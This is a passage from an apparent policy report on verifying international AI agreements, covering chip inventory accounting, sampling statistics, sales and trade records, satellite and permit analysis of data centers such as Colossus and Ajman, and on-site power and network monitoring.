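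Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. On the strict standard, companies left 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings out of their accounts of the changes. These figures are tentative because a language model did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the entries individually, and no second person coded them independently. Companies could produce this pattern without intending to deceive, because the people who write a summary of changes may not know about all of them.

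Auditors have a practical problem when a company changes its commitments. California requires a company that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the justification need not list the changes. Zhu argues that companies should have to list each one. The best existing practice is to publish a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, as Anthropic has done for recent versions of its main framework. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found that the redline marked all five important changes, while the company's shorter summaries missed two of them when judged by the strict standard.

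Zhu also found nine files that companies had replaced with altered text under the same web address or version label. A verifying body should therefore store its own dated copy of every declaration. Otherwise a party could revise an old figure after an inspection and claim it had been correct all along.

### Balancing a chip account

An auditor can test an inventory before visiting anything by checking whether its numbers add up. The IAEA does this with nuclear material, combining each facility's inventory with its reported changes and then comparing the result with what inspectors find. The same calculation works for chips. Suppose an operator with a single model of chip reports these figures for a year:

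| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 |
| Received | + 40,000 |
| Transferred to others | − 10,000 |
| Retired | − 5,000 |
| Expected closing stock | 125,000 |
| Inspectors' count | 122,000 |
| Left to explain | 3,000 |

The 3,000 missing H100s are only 2.4% of the expected stock, but together they could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about ten days. Nuclear inspectors expect a small gap because plants handle powders and liquids that nobody can measure exactly. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so the gap should be close to zero, and the auditor can identify the missing ones.

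Innocent explanations for the discrepancy should each leave evidence. If the chips were on a lorry on the day of the count, a delivery note will show it and they will appear in the next count. If they failed and a technician threw them away without recording it, the maker may have warranty claims for some of them. If a clerk entered one delivery twice, the seller's invoices will show 37,000 chips instead of 40,000. The auditor should worry when none of these records exists, or when the operator offers a new explanation each time one fails.

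An account can also balance and still be false. If the operator secretly moved 3,000 chips out and brought in 3,000 undeclared ones, the inspectors would still count 125,000. Comparing serial numbers would expose the swap. But balancing the account cannot reveal chips that the operator left out of the opening stock and kept elsewhere, because they never enter the calculation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) extends the method from possession of chips to their use and calls it compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what it used its chips for, the verifying body checks it, and the operator then shows that too little unexplained time remains for a prohibited run. For example, 40,000 H100s provide 1.2 million chip-days in a 30-day month. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs about 29,000 chip-days, so the register must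 account for nearly 98% of the available time to rule one out. The verifying body must also carry unexplained time forward from month to month, because an operator could pause a run and resume it later.

### How many entries to check

Confirming that each chip matches its entry in the declaration is harder than counting chips, because an inspector may have to open a server to read a serial number. Inspectors can instead check a random sample. If 1% of the entries are false, each check has a 99% chance of picking a true one, so the chance that *n* checks find no false entries is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls below 5% at 299 checks, which gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry.

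The result depends heavily on the share of false entries but hardly at all on the length of the list, provided the list is much longer than the sample. The next table applies this result to the operator's 125,000 expected chips. It also shows how long the falsely listed chips would need for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP if they were H100s running together elsewhere.

| False entries | Share of the list | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
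|---|---|---|---|
| 6,250 | 5% | 5 days | 59 |
| 3,000 | 2.4% | 10 days | 124 |
| 1,250 | 1% | 23 days | 299 |
| 125 | 0.1% | 8 months | about 3,000 |
| 16 | 0.013% | 5 years | about 21,000 |

Inspectors must therefore check more entries to catch a small deception than a large one. An operator that filled its gap of 3,000 chips with invented entries would probably be caught in an afternoon. To find 16 missing chips, inspectors would have to examine about a sixth of the stock, though so few chips can do little on their own. The parties should choose the sample size based on the amount of compute that concerns them. Always testing 299 entries would be too lax for an operator with millions of chips, since 1% of its stock could be tens of thousands.

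The arithmetic assumes that the inspectors choose at random from the whole list, after the operator has submitted it. If they sample only one building, they could miss false entries that the operator had concentrated in another. A single false entry may be a typing error rather than fraud, but it gives the inspectors a reason to draw a larger sample and see whether the errors favour the operator.

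Picking chips from the list and looking for them in the building tests whether the declaration is correct. Inspectors can also pick chips in the building and check that they are listed. An unlisted chip shows that the declaration is incomplete. This second sample takes little extra work once the inspectors are inside, but it covers only the buildings they can enter.

Declared safety tests are usually few enough for the auditor to check every one with the outside tester.

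### Comparing a declaration with sales and trade records

The operator in the example reported receiving 40,000 chips. The sellers should have records of those chips, and so should two customs services if the chips crossed a border. If the sellers' records show 46,000, the other 6,000 may have been in transit at the end of the year, or a customs office may have classed them as complete servers. The operator may also have resold them abroad or left them out of its declaration. More chips declared than sold would suggest smuggling or an uncounted domestic supplier.

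This comparison works because the parties have different reasons to misreport. A government that buys restricted chips may want to hide them, while an exporting government that enforces the restriction wants to know where they went. If both governments wanted to conceal a sale, their records could match and still be false. The chip maker's shipping list would then be the best remaining check, especially if it included serial numbers.

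Researchers without access to shipping lists can estimate sales from financial reports. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the revenue that the company reports each quarter, estimates how much came from each chip model, and divides by the price. If a model brought in $3 billion at $30,000 a chip, Nvidia sold 100,000 chips, but if the price was actually $40,000, it sold only 75,000. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end of most estimates is about twice the low end, and the estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable and those for Amazon the least.

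The timing is also imprecise, because Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to the company that assembles the servers, weeks or months before the chips are used in a data center. Public estimates could therefore show that a country left out half its chips, but they could not reveal the operator's missing 3,000. The verifying body would need confidential records from the manufacturers to find those.

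The estimates do give a sense of the total that declarations would have to cover. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on frontier AI chips totaling 20.2 million H100-equivalents, of which 15.7 million, or 78%, had a known corporate owner. They call these units "chips", but ChinaTalk's reference to the same total confirms that they are H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China as a group and 3.36 million to other owners. Those other owners include well-known smaller companies, so a chip without a named owner in this dataset is not necessarily hidden.

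Ownership of AI compute is concentrated, which makes the auditor's work easier. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Full declarations from these five American companies would therefore cover most of it, although the declarations most in doubt would probably come from other owners.

The 20.2 million figure is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 18 November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate the total would pass 50 million by the end of 2026. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the chips it makes for Google, equivalent to 2 million H100s or about a tenth of the earlier total. With growth this fast, more than half of the capacity in a closing inventory would have arrived since the opening one.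 An accurate opening declaration would lose much of its value within a year unless the parties also reported transfers promptly, perhaps every month.

China is a harder case for this kind of audit. ChinaTalk estimated its compute by adding up four sources of supply, in H100-equivalents:

| Source of China's compute | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
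| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The ranges are narrower where the records are better. Legal purchases have the narrowest range because the sellers are public companies that file accounts. The smuggling estimate is so fragile that news of a single alleged scheme raised the central figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. A second researcher started from demand, estimating how much compute Chinese developers would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two worked separately, so their agreement is some evidence for the figure, but ChinaTalk considers the result reliable only to within a factor of ten.

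These estimates could not refute a Chinese declaration of either 2 million or 4 million H100-equivalents. Cloud companies have better records of the largest item in the table, the rented chips, because they know who their customers are. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

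## Open-source information: satellite images, permits and public statements

Cloud companies can't easily hide their data centers, even if they decline to say who rents the chips inside. A large AI data center usually has rows of cooling machines outside and a substation nearby, and in many places its builder has filed documents with a local permit office. Analysts can study all of this without the owner's consent. They find a site, identify it as an AI data center, estimate its capacity, and update the record as the site grows.

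### Collecting the material

The IAEA has kept an internal database for this kind of work, the Open Source Information System (OSIS), since the mid-1990s. Staff at first searched the web by hand and saved pages as PDFs, according to *OSIS 2.0* (Skoeld 2018), which describes the more automated version the agency launched that year.

According to Krawec, OSIS software currently searches twice a day for keywords about nuclear technology and retrieves news reports, government publications, company announcements, journal articles, social media posts, photos and videos. It tags each item with the country, facility, publisher and stage of nuclear fuel production, and uses AI to predict how relevant the item is. Each analyst covers several countries and spends between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items and correcting their tags. The agency then uses the confirmed items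 in its yearly review of each state.

Skoeld considers it essential that people keep judging relevance, and asks how far automation can go before the results become less reliable. Even so, the agency has continued to automate. *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges in the Collection* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) reports that IAEA staff are developing machine learning to classify open-source items and to detect changes between satellite images.

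Krawec's proposed "OSIS for AI" would be public. It would gather model releases, research papers, company disclosures, patent filings, social media posts and shipping information about computing hardware, and tag them by country, company, model and hardware. She expects its coverage to be incomplete.

If the database is public, outsiders could correct its mistakes, but a government planning a secret site could also learn which clues had exposed earlier sites, or plant false items for the software to collect. The IAEA avoids this risk by keeping OSIS internal. A verifying body could reduce the risk by publishing the items it collects but not its analysts' conclusions.

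A public database of data centers already exists. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its researchers find sites through company announcements, news, other databases, social media and their own earlier work. Sometimes they find other sites while studying one. For example, they noticed Amazon and Microsoft sites near a Meta data center in Ohio.

### Identifying a data center from above

A hall full of AI chips looks much like a warehouse in a satellite image, since both are large buildings with flat, pale roofs. Epoch AI therefore looks for three features together: cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof; a row of backup generators, usually diesel; and a substation. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to Krawec's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite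 Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists).

The features vary between countries. American substations usually stand in the open, while those in China are often inside a building, and those in the United Arab Emirates may be indoors because of the heat. An analyst trained on American sites could miss indoor substations.

Researchers rarely discover a site from satellite images alone. Epoch AI searched images of Madison County, Mississippi, because the *New York Times* had reported that Amazon had data centers in the state. Its researchers noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

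The cost of images also affects how closely analysts can watch. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with ten-metre pixels, enough to show cleared land and new buildings. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need pixels of about 30 centimetres or less, and a recent image that sharp costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, monthly images of 75 sites would cost $900,000 a year, which is a lot for a research group but little for a government-funded organisation.

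### From cooling equipment to a chip count

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a statistical model that estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. Three formulas then lead from the cooling units to the chips:

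IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the site's total power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI usually assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The last two overheads cover the other parts of an AI server and the equipment outside those servers.

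Suppose an image shows 36 chillers, and the model estimates that each can remove 1.5 megawatts of heat, for a total of 54 megawatts. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, the IT power is about 49 megawatts. An H100 uses 700 watts. If the two remaining overheads multiply this by 1.74, a factor Epoch AI uses for some servers, each chip accounts for about 1.2 kilowatts. The building therefore has enough cooling for about 40,000 H100s.

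The calculation assumes that the chips are H100s, but the image can't show the chip type. When Epoch AI doesn't know the type, it infers it from what the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site running by the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia's B200. This is reasonable, but it makes the result depend partly on Epoch AI's own data about chip sales and ownership. An auditor who used both the sales data and the site estimate to check a declaration would count some of the same evidence twice.

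Permits can provide firmer figures. Because backup generators pollute the air, data centers normally need an air permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their combined capacity is often close to the site's peak power demand, although the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup than that. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

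Companies disclose some details themselves. Crusoe, which builds data centers, published the power capacity and number of chips at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI has six estimates of the site's power to compare. If a company discloses the number and type of its chips, analysts can also calculate the IT power from them and compare it with the estimate from the cooling equipment.

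### How accurate and complete the estimates are

Epoch AI tested its cooling model on a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. An image showed seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from the size of the fans. A permit listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which by standard conversions corresponds to a cooling capacity of about 212 megawatts.

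Few sites allow such a direct test. Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. For other sites, it compared the model's results with reference values, some of them also estimates, and the results were between 77% and 118% of those values. The errors were larger before Epoch AI adjusted the model, partly using the reference data, so the model may be less accurate on unfamiliar sites. Further analysis suggests that 80% of Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

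For the building with 36 chillers, a factor of 1.4 either way gives a range of about 29,000 to 56,000 H100s. This is enough to show that the site exceeds a threshold of 10,000, but it would not reveal 3,000 chips left out of a declaration of 40,000. One estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

A misidentified cooling system can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI's researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and their model produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They noticed the mistake because the estimate was so implausible, but they might not have noticed an error of 50%.

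Epoch AI's database of data centers has grown quickly since its launch, when it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). *AI Data Centers* records that by August 2026 it included 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. On 3 December 2026 its estimated coverage was 46% of global AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The world total is also an estimate, based on chip sales, so nobody can say with confidence whether the database covers more than half of the world's AI compute.

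Epoch AI concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so a site missing from its data is not necessarily hidden. Because small sites are also harder to find, an open-source list alone is a poor guide to completeness.

### A company announcement: Ajman

In a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Krawec compared Khazna Data Centers' announcements with satellite images of a data center under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The company planned 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. It announced on 15 October 2024 that work had begun, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed ground.

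On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken on 3 April shows that workers had not finished the foundations on the eastern side. The 18-day gap between the image and the announcement leaves a little doubt, but later images remove most of it. In late May and June, workers were still covering the foundation layer with what appear to be concrete slabs, and the metal frames were only nearing completion in August. Krawec acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

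Khazna also changed its schedule. It first said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, less than a year after the announcement, although most data centers take 18 to 30 months. By April 2025 it expected to finish the first phase in December 2026.

Finishing a building late does not break any AI commitment, and companies often announce optimistic dates to attract customers. A verifying body could still consider Khazna's record when deciding how much to trust its next announcement.

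### A permit dispute: Colossus

The study's second case is Colossus, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI trains its Grok models. The company installed gas turbines there to generate electricity. After residents reported the turbines in the summer of 2024, the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that has since taken xAI to court, asked the county for the permits and learned that there were none. According to the group's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, the company applied for a permit covering 15 turbines in January 2025.

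In April the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines at xAI's datacenter. Its *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) reported that the turbines could together generate 422 megawatts. The mayor of Memphis then said that only 15 were running. Thermal images from a second flight by the group showed heat from more than 30.

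The photographs established the number of turbines but not whether xAI had broken the law. Krawec calls the 35 turbines a clear violation of what the company had permission to install. The company argued that they were temporary and too small to need permits under the federal Clean Air Act, and the county health department agreed, according to E&E News' *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines*. Officials cited an exemption that allowed 364 days of operation without a permit, but a lawyer for the environmental group said no such exemption existed for turbines (Fortune, 2025).

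In June the lawyers gave notice that they intended to sue, and xAI removed the turbines its application did not cover. The threat may have prompted the removal, but the local chamber of commerce had already said that some of the temporary turbines would be removed, according to the Memphis Flyer. On 2 July 2025 the county approved 15 permanent turbines with equipment to reduce their emissions and said that xAI met all the applicable rules (Tri-State Defender). A satellite image from 19 October shows 12 turbines, which Krawec takes as a sign that the company was staying within its limit.

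By then xAI was also running turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data center. It had 18 turbines there in the summer of 2025 and later 57, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Mississippi does not require an air permit for mobile generators that operate for less than a year. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stated that even temporary turbines need permits, which undercut the argument xAI had used in Memphis (TechSpot's *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center*). The state approved 41 turbines at Southaven in March. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April, and the Justice Department sided with the company in June.

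An AI agreement would raise the same difficulties. Analysts who counted only the Memphis turbines could have reported in October that the company was complying, while unpermitted turbines ran at another site. The parties would also need to define terms such as "temporary" in advance, because counting turbines could not settle whether they were temporary.

Colossus also offers a more favourable example of combining sources. The city's utility had published an annotated satellite image showing that a planned substation would supply 150 megawatts. Krawec saw a third substation of similar size in a later image and inferred that it had a similar capacity. The utility's announcement of another 150 megawatts supports her inference.

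### What images cannot show

Researchers disagree about how useful satellite images are for tracking compute. Late in 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that their value is limited because it is hard to extract the number of chips, their type or their power use from them. Krawec accepts that the images don't show the chips, but considers them useful for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's results since then suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power use, but they were right about chip type, which analysts still have to infer from other evidence.

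Satellite images of some data centers reveal little even about power. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. Images taken during construction may help, because the foundations can show where the rows of equipment will stand.

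Satellite images also don't show who is using a data center, and rental agreements are often secret. If two developers share a building, nobody can tell from the images how much of its power each one uses.

A satellite image can't show what a data center's chips are computing, so analysts can calculate only what the site could compute. Open sources are therefore much more useful for checking commitments about the size and location of data centers than for checking commitments about training or safety tests.

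Thermal images can show whether equipment is running, as they did in Memphis. Krawec suggests more research with satellites such as HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, which can record heat in 3.5-metre pixels. Thermal images would still not show what a computation is for.

### Countries that publish few permits

American local governments often put permits online, but practice varies within the United States and even more between countries. Where no permits are available, analysts must rely on images, scattered announcements and assumptions, but they can still learn a lot. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry last updated on 6 November 2026, gives estimates of 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents for a data center in Inner Mongolia, China.

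The researchers used visual clues to judge when buildings started operating. Coloured smears over the cooling fans suggested that the blades were turning, because some satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment. They also looked for parked cars and for water vapour above the cooling towers. For another building, they found a local government notice that it had passed a completion step in September 2026. They allowed three more months to install servers and estimated that it would open on 22 December.

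The compute figure is less certain than these dates. Epoch AI believes the site uses two models of Huawei's Ascend chips, which perform fewer operations per watt than an H100. If the same 170 megawatts ran H100s at 1.2 kilowatts each, the estimate would be about 140,000 instead of 81,000. Epoch AI also reduced its figures because about 76% of the racks in the wider Horinger area were reportedly in use. If Huawei's own buildings were full, their compute would be nearly a third higher. A hardware declaration would settle which chips the site uses and how full its buildings are, whereas a permit might not.

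Future plans are even harder to establish. According to one report, the campus could grow to 50 buildings, but Epoch AI treats this as unconfirmed. As of August 2026, its researchers could see only one new building under construction.

A verifying body that relied on open sources would know most about the countries that publish most. If it found ten discrepancies in the United States and two in China, the difference might have more to do with how much American permit offices publish than with China being more honest. Epoch AI compensates a little by including smaller sites outside the United States than inside it. An agreement could do more by requiring every party to submit the same construction documents for large data centers, whether or not its local governments publish them.

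### Forged images and misleading statements

Analysts also have to check whether the material is genuine. During the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the *Tehran Times*, a newspaper with links to the Iranian state, posted two images that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian strike. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the site was an American naval base in Bahrain. The first image matched a Google Earth image from February 2025, including the positions of the vehicles, and the second was AI-generated. Google's detection tool found the company's hidden watermark in the second image, according to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*.

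Iran had attacked the Bahrain base, and genuine satellite images showed damage there, which made the forgery harder to dismiss even though its details were false. DW also mentions faked satellite images from the tensions between India and Pakistan in 2025.

Forgers can impersonate sources as well as fake pictures. An account on X used the name and logo of MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyses satellite images, to publish false pictures of burning oil fields. Taipei Times (2026) reported on other accounts that posed as open-source investigators. An automatic system that identified sources by name or logo could have collected these posts and labelled them as expert analysis.

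None of these forgeries involved a data center, but the same methods would work on images of one. Someone could add cooling units to an image of a rival's warehouse, or remove them from an image of their own site. A verifying body can protect itself by buying images directly from the satellite company, keeping the original files, and checking any surprising image against one from a different company.

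Those precautions do not help when the satellite has photographed a decoy. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* notes that Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on its runways. These would appear in a genuine satellite image. For a data center, the equivalent might be dummy chillers beside an empty hall. Analysts could look for a matching substation, turning fans or heat, but a determined government could imitate some of those too, so an inspection would be a better test.

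Company statements mislead more often because they are vague than because they are forged. A GB200 is a unit containing two of Nvidia's B200 chips, and an NVL72 is a server with 72 B200s. An announcement of "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" could therefore mean 50,000 B200s, 100,000 if it counts GB200 units, or 3.6 million if it counts servers. Epoch AI has found that such statements usually mean 50,000. Nvidia's data sheets can also mislead, because they normally advertise a speed that applies only to a special kind of calculation and is twice the speed relevant to most uses.

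Permits and announcements also describe plans, which change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, so an analyst who relied on the original schedule would have counted capacity the company did not yet have.

### When companies withhold images

A few companies sell most of the detailed satellite images that outsiders use, and they can stop selling them. During the Gaza war, the American company Planet Labs delayed its images of the territory by 30 days. After the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, the company delayed images of the Middle East by 96 hours and then by two weeks, according to *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026). The two-week delay covered the Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates, where the Ajman data center is.

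In April Planet Labs went further and withheld images of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March. It said the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do this (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Planet's larger competitor Vantor said the government had not contacted it, but it was already limiting access to parts of the region under its own policy.

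Planet Labs said it wanted to prevent adversaries from using the images in attacks. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, some space specialists thought Iran might be obtaining commercial images, but there was no evidence that its forces had used any from an American company. The restrictions also affected people investigating the war. A researcher at Bellingcat, a group of open-source investigators, said delays made its early findings less certain, although older images still helped establish where an event had happened (GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026)).

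SatNews (2026) reported in July that Planet Labs had reopened the archive after nearly four months. The company's satellites had kept taking pictures, so analysts could reconstruct what they had missed. A similar restriction on images of data centers would therefore mainly delay a discovery rather than prevent it. The delay could still matter, because sites change quickly. Horinger's estimated compute rose from 19,000 to 41,000 H100-equivalents between March and May 2026.

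The United States also has a conflict of interest. It would be one of the main parties to any AI agreement, and its law allows the government to restrict the sale of detailed images by American companies. A verifying body would therefore need contracts with suppliers in several countries, including companies such as Airbus in Europe, whose images Epoch AI already uses. It could also ask the parties to promise not to block images of data centers. The 1972 treaty on missile defences is a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in it not to interfere with the satellites each used to check on the other. If commercial suppliers stopped providing images, Sentinel-2 could still provide free ones, but at ten metres a pixel analysts would be able to see a new building but not count its fans.

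## Independent measurements, and the access each one needs

Satellite images can locate a data center and suggest how much power it draws. The verifying body needs closer access to learn which chips are inside and what they are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of doing this, based on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. One relies on security features inside AI chips. Two use separate devices, one to copy data from network cables and the other to measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff who agree to interviews, and national intelligence agencies.

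Each approach should be able to work alone, so that if one fails, the others still work. Each would have to confirm that declared work took place as described, that the declared model meets the agreed rules, that the chips in known data centers did no other large-scale work, and that no large facility is undeclared. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

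| Approach | Access it needs | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chip designs and the software that controls the chips | Chip designs, and models if the protection fails | Available on leading chips, but probably not secure against states |
| Network taps | Cables into the data center, and perhaps between its chips | Customers' messages, training data, model weights | Ordinary taps are on sale; versions for rival states are still designs |
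| Power and other sensors, plus re-running of declared work | Servers' power supplies, and records of the work | Timing and amount of work; models during a re-run | Meters exist; the analysis needs more research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Regular private contact with staff | Whatever the staff know | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Staff time, for agreed questions | Whatever the staff let slip | Could start soon |
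| National intelligence | No cooperation from the inspected party | The intelligence agency's own sources | Already in use |

### Inspectors and cameras

The monitoring devices would be of little use without inspections and cameras, which Baker and colleagues treat as supplements to the six approaches. Someone has to install each power meter and confirm that no cable bypasses it.

Inspections are also the technical method that could start soonest. Scher and Thiergart think states could begin at once if they agreed to let foreign inspectors in. The inspectors would count the chips of each type at a site and set up cameras to show that none left the building between visits. The cameras would have tamper-evident cases, so inspectors could see on their next visit whether anyone had opened one.

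The IAEA also inspects facilities during construction and compares them with their declared designs. In a data center, the same check would help establish that the building has no hidden room for more chips. Inspectors could also trace a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction, which would test the chip balance at every stage.

A visitor walking through a data center can learn its layout and security, among other things. Even a site's location and capacity can reveal strategically sensitive information, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Nuclear arms inspectors work under constant escort to protect this kind of information. IAEA inspectors also read their instruments on site, under the owner's supervision, instead of having the data sent to them. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments prepare now by building AI facilities away from advanced military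 equipment, so that later inspections would put fewer other secrets at risk.

### Measuring power

An electricity meter on each server can show how many hours its chips were active. The verifying body can then test whether the work in the operator's register explains all of those hours. One method uses this formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of the peak achieved)

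Suppose the meters show that 40,000 H100s were active throughout a 30-day month, a total of 28.8 million chip-hours. The operator declares a single training run of 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the chips achieved 40% of their peak, the run accounts for 27.1 million chip-hours, and the remaining 1.7 million would be enough for two runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. But if they achieved only 37.6%, the declared run accounts for all 28.8 million.

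The verifying body would therefore need to know the chips' efficiency very precisely to enforce a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at this site. Under a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the same uncertainty would hardly matter, because the unexplained time amounts to less than 3% of a prohibited run. Efficiency is hard to determine because chips can run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their peak, depending on the work. Baker and colleagues conclude that external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

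Another method compares the pattern of power use with the pattern that the declared work should produce. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a November experiment in which the verifier has temporary access to the operator's hardware and records the electric current while the chips do permitted work. A statistical model fitted to these recordings then flags any activity that doesn't resemble them, so it needs no examples of prohibited training. The paper also reports that a classifier distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on families of AI models that were not in its training data. At that accuracy, a verifying body that classified 1,000 recordings a month would get about 30 wrong, so one alarm would justify a question to the operator but not an accusation.

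Scher and Thiergart had expected this kind of classification to be difficult against a well-resourced state, but more feasible if the verifier could temporarily see the operator's code. It can show that chips are training a model, but not whether the training uses a prohibited method or how large the run has become.

Power measurements reveal little about the content of the work, which should make them easier for a government to accept. The access needed depends on the precision required. A few standard meters can cover a whole building, while precise readings for each chip may require changes to server design.

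### Recording network traffic

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. The technology is well established outside AI. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp traffic on its exchange network. Cankaya (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites this example in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* and proposes using taps to check an agreement between rival states.

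A tap can establish different things depending on which cable it is on. The cables that connect a data center to the outside world carry users' questions, the model's answers, and files. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device for these outer cables. It would record any results that left the building, but it would not directly show what the chips had computed. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

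Cables between the chips carry far more data, including the numbers that chips exchange during training. Taps on these cables could help show that a group of chips ran only the declared work. Engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced equipment in a data center to cover all of this traffic. Baker and colleagues also say nobody has worked out how to reconstruct the work from the recordings.

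Raw recordings would contain customers' messages and possibly the model itself, so the verifying body would receive only hashes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from data. The same data always give the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. Handing over a hash therefore commits an operator to a particular record without revealing it.

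Inspectors could check that a group of chips is unable to join a larger training run efficiently, without recording any traffic, by confirming that the cables linking it to other chips are slow. Chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer questions mostly need to send out text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and only a slow connection to everything else. Such a group could still serve users. Experiments in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* support this distinction. In 2026, the engineering company Amodo Design built a prototype that limits the connections of a single server tray.

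### Checking a declared training run

During training, a developer regularly saves the model's weights in a file called a checkpoint. A training run therefore consists of many segments, each leading from one checkpoint to the next, and someone else can repeat a segment to see whether it gives the same result. Baker and colleagues' method for re-running segments and Cankaya's system for securing the evidence fit together in six steps:

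1. Taps copy the network traffic and meters log the power use while the developer trains the model. The developer saves the checkpoints, training data and code.
2. The taps calculate hashes of the traffic, and the developer does the same for its own files. The verifying body stores the hashes, while the developer keeps the data. The developer also recalculates the taps' hashes to make sure that they sent out nothing else.
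3. The verifying body chooses some segments at random. It does this after receiving the hashes, so the developer could not have known which segments to prepare.
4. The developer loads the checkpoints, data and code for those segments into a small, isolated group of computers, which confirms that they match the stored hashes.
5. These computers start from the earlier checkpoint and repeat the training.
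6. They compare the result with the later checkpoint and report whether the two agree.

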